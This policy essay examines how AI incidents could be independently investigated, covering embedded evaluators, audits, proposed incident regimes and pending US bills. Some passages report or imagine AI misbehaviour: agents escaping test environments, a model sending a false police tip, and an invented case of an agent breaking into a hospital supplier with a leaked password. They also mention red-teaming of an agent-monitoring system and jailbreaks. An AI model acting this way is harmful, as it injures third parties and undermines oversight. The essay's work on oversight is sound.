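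These terms seem to have come late. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing two unnamed people, says that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, and that Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. METR is the only evaluator with Anthropic's highest level of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, need permission to publish (UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*).

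OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but considers them well short of what Altman promised. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, testing claims about, for example, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models used only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

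None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that.

These projects could still produce good research, but they are a weak basis for responding to an incident. An evaluator with a fixed topic and end date has no clear right to set that work aside and investigate a break-in the day after it happens. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, using Hugging Face as its example, but was given a narrower assignment.

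Embedded evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, a written rule that staff may answer an evaluator's questions about an incident would help both sides.

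The security specialist Jacob Krell objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Simple arithmetic supports his objection, since keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week. That is the work of just over four full-time people, which would leave fewer than two for everything else.

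Evaluators can take turns on call, and they can sample the records instead of reading them all. Small teams have also found real problems. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stationed at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, as Ortega notes. A plant's owner cannot remove those inspectors, whereas METR's access to Anthropic depends on a contract that Anthropic chose to sign.

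### Auditors and the clearinghouse

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised at the White House on 29 September to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, but Illinois will require outside audits from 2028.

The federal FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring an annual audit of developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Roughly the five largest would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment. An earlier House draft would have had CAISI certify these organisations (Cybersecurity Dive).

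Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed different ways to choose auditors. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with a way for people to report misconduct. A register helps a developer find an auditor quickly, but doesn't give the auditor access to anything. The protection in SB 813 would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for a lenient certifier.

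An annual auditor could check, before any incident, whether a developer can retrieve its test records. The auditor could pick a random test run from three months earlier and ask for the full transcript, the exact model and the name of whoever was on call. If the developer can't produce them, it has a chance to fix the problem before anybody urgently needs the records. An annual auditor is of little use on the day of an incident, because most audits check whether a company followed its own rules over the past year.

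Audits also have the usual conflict of interest, since the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists wants a federal clearinghouse to assign auditors instead. Developers that opt in would pay a fee towards a pool of accredited auditors, and the clearinghouse would assign them to jobs. This would go further than financial auditing, where a board oversees the accountants but companies still choose their own auditors. For incidents, the clearinghouse could keep an on-call list of auditors who have already signed confidentiality agreements and have no ties to the developer.

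A developer with something to hide could stay out of a voluntary scheme. Lawmakers could prevent this by accepting only audits that the clearinghouse had assigned. Any developer that the law requires to have an audit would then, in practice, have to join.

Deciding what accreditation should certify is harder. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as they move from single models to groups of agents, and called the situation "a mess". If the clearinghouse accredited particular tests, it could lock in poor ones. It would do better to accredit auditors based on how they work, including whether they disclose conflicts of interest and publish the number of runs, and let them choose the tests.

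### A national-security incident regime

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research proposes giving a government agency more power than any of the bodies above. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document. The developer would have to tell the agency within 24 hours of discovering one.

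This definition avoids the main problem with the state reporting laws, which can require a developer to judge whether an event increased catastrophic risk. If a developer had claimed that its agents could not leave their test environment, the first escape would be reportable even if it harmed nobody.

Developers would have an incentive to claim as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He doesn't specify how much an event must weaken a claim before it counts, and lawyers would dispute that threshold.

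In his worked example, a criminal uses a model to prepare deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid. The developer reports this six hours after discovering it, and the agency warns the grid's operator. The agency starts its full investigation 20 days after the report. It obtains the complete logs and access to the model, including the scores the model gives to possible next words, and finds that the criminal used a new jailbreak. It then turns the jailbreak into a set of tests that every developer must run before releasing a model.

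That last step is the most valuable part of the proposal, because one company's failure would improve testing at the others. A developer could patch or retire the model during the 20-day gap, so the duty to preserve it should begin with the first report. The regime also covers only publicly released models, which would have excluded the main model in the July attack. Ortega says that developers could in principle write these cases for internal use too, which looks essential after that attack.

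He does not discuss whether an agency would have the technical capacity for such investigations. CAISI would be the obvious candidate, but it has a small budget and reportedly may not publish its findings. The agency could hire accredited evaluators and use its legal powers to get them access.

### What carries over from other industries

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicine and dams. They found that few systems combine learning from incidents with punishing those responsible, because the two aims require opposite designs. People report mistakes less readily to an office that can fine them. Markey's board is mainly for learning, while Ortega's agency would both investigate and give orders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also does both, so the combination can work, but a country that set up both the board and the agency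 should probably keep the board's interviews out of the agency's penalty cases.

Another lesson is to collect reports from many kinds of people. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, such as pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's systems. Most reports came through one channel, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total and added details to another 7%. A second channel may matter more in AI, because the developer and the victim often each have evidence the other lacks, as they did in July.

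Other practices carry over less well. Wei and Heim consider incident investigation in AI immature, and nobody has decades of similar failures to compare a new one with. Even mature industries can learn slowly. After the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, new fire-safety rules took until 1980. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times in five years, so investigators would need to publish provisional lessons within weeks.

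### What to agree beforehand

In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and strengthen their controls before restarting. The guidance also covers near misses. It is a good checklist for a developer, but an outsider needs some further written commitments.

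| Subject | What the agreement should say |
|---|---|
| The model | The developer freezes the exact version after an alert and may not delete it until the investigators agree |
| A version without safeguards | The developer prepares one for each major model, and outsiders may run it only on the developer's premises |
| Logs | Full transcripts stay for a fixed period, in storage that no agent can alter, and investigators draw their own samples |
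| Secure premises | A room, computers and an isolated test network are ready to use |
| Clearances | Several evaluators already hold them, for incidents involving weapons |
| Computing budget | A fixed amount is available without further approval |
| Publication | Investigators need no approval, redactions fall into listed categories, and the developer has a deadline for requesting them |
| Second evaluator | The agreement names one, with its own right to samples and to the model |

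Much of this has a precedent. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That exercise was planned, but the same terms could apply in an emergency.

The version without safeguards is the riskiest item, because anyone who stole it would have a powerful model that refuses nothing. Evaluators also have security weaknesses. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, but METR still had two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. These incidents are a good reason to keep the weights on the developer's premises.

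Computing costs relatively little, at least for cyber tests. Clearances need the most notice because a government cannot vet someone properly in a few days.

Naming a second evaluator may be difficult. According to Reuters, developers have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but so few people are qualified that it could leave nobody free to check the first team's work. A rule against sharing information between teams, like the one METR accepted at Anthropic, would interfere less with such checks.

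### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased coding model. At 2 am on a Sunday, one of its agents uses a leaked password to enter the ordering system of a hospital supplier. The developer has embedded evaluators and has agreed to all the terms above.

| Time after the alert | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The alert reaches the developer's responder and the on-call evaluator together; the responder stops the connected runs |
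| 30 minutes | The developer's systems save the model, prompts, tools and logs in protected storage |
| 2 hours | The developer warns the supplier, which replaces the password and keeps its own logs |
| 5 hours | The supplier's login records match the transcript, so the evaluator confirms the event and identifies the model |
| 8 hours | The developer sends a short first notice to the government agency, which orders it to keep the evidence |
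| 24 hours | The evaluator has searched 300 randomly chosen transcripts out of the model's last 30,000 and found no other break-in |
| 36 hours | Copies of the model have repeated the task in a simulated network, 60 times with the original prompt and 60 times with a mistake in it corrected |
| 4 days | The version without safeguards has finished a dozen runs on a cyber range |
| 5 days | A second evaluator has reproduced one of the successful runs and drawn a fresh sample |
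| 7 days | The evaluators publish a provisional account |

Suppose the agent broke in during 12 of the 60 runs with the original prompt and 2 of the 60 with the corrected one. The rates are 20% (95% interval about 12% to 32%) and 3% (about 1% to 11%). The mistake in the prompt would then explain much of the behaviour but not all of it, so fixing the prompt would not be enough to justify a restart.

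Although none of the 300 sampled transcripts contained a break-in, up to about 1% of all the transcripts, or 300 of them, still could. The evaluators also wouldn't know after a week why the model had learned to use leaked passwords. To find out, they would need its training records and probably several more weeks. The public board could take over at this point and examine what the staff knew, why the password worked and whether anyone had ignored earlier warnings.

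The timetable starts with an alert, and no agreement helps without one. In July, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, Hoefer reports. With the same delay, the hospital supplier would have had an intruder's login in its records for two months before the alert in the first row of the table.

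The plan could also fail at the eighth hour if the developer's lawyers withheld the supplier's name as confidential or kept the evaluators out until the company understood the problem. With only a contract, the evaluators could protest publicly and perhaps sue, but a law like the one Ortega proposes would allow the agency to order the developer to let them continue.

### Proposals before Congress

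Several bills would create parts of this arrangement, but none had become law by the start of December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act | Create an independent board with subpoena power | Markey introduced it in September |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | Create a board inside CISA without enforcement powers | Representatives Luttrell and Torres introduced it on 18 November |
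| Senator Mark Warner's bill | Create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in the Commerce Department's standards institute | Bill text from July |
| FRONTIER Act | Require incident reports, audits and, for the largest developers, licensed verifiers | Introduced on 23 July; a sponsor outlined changes on 19 November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require incident reports within 15 days and let the government order a shutdown | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
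| American AI Security Act | Require the National Security Agency (NSA) to test powerful models before release | Introduced on 10 November and referred to two committees |

Under the U.S. Senate (2026) text, officials would choose the members of Warner's board, so it would be less independent of the administration than a board whose members need Senate approval.

Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the bill would probably not have covered that attack. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Because so many of this year's known incidents began in evaluations, the testing exclusion would make the bill much less useful for confirming incidents.

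The American AI Security Act deals with model releases, but it could help after an incident because the NSA would already have tested the model. Its sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). He is right about clearances, though the NSA might be even less willing than CAISI to publish its findings.

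Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and Lieu wants his passed by then. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and have promised many investigations of technology companies. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special committee on AI because it would take over part of their work. A new bill would also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.
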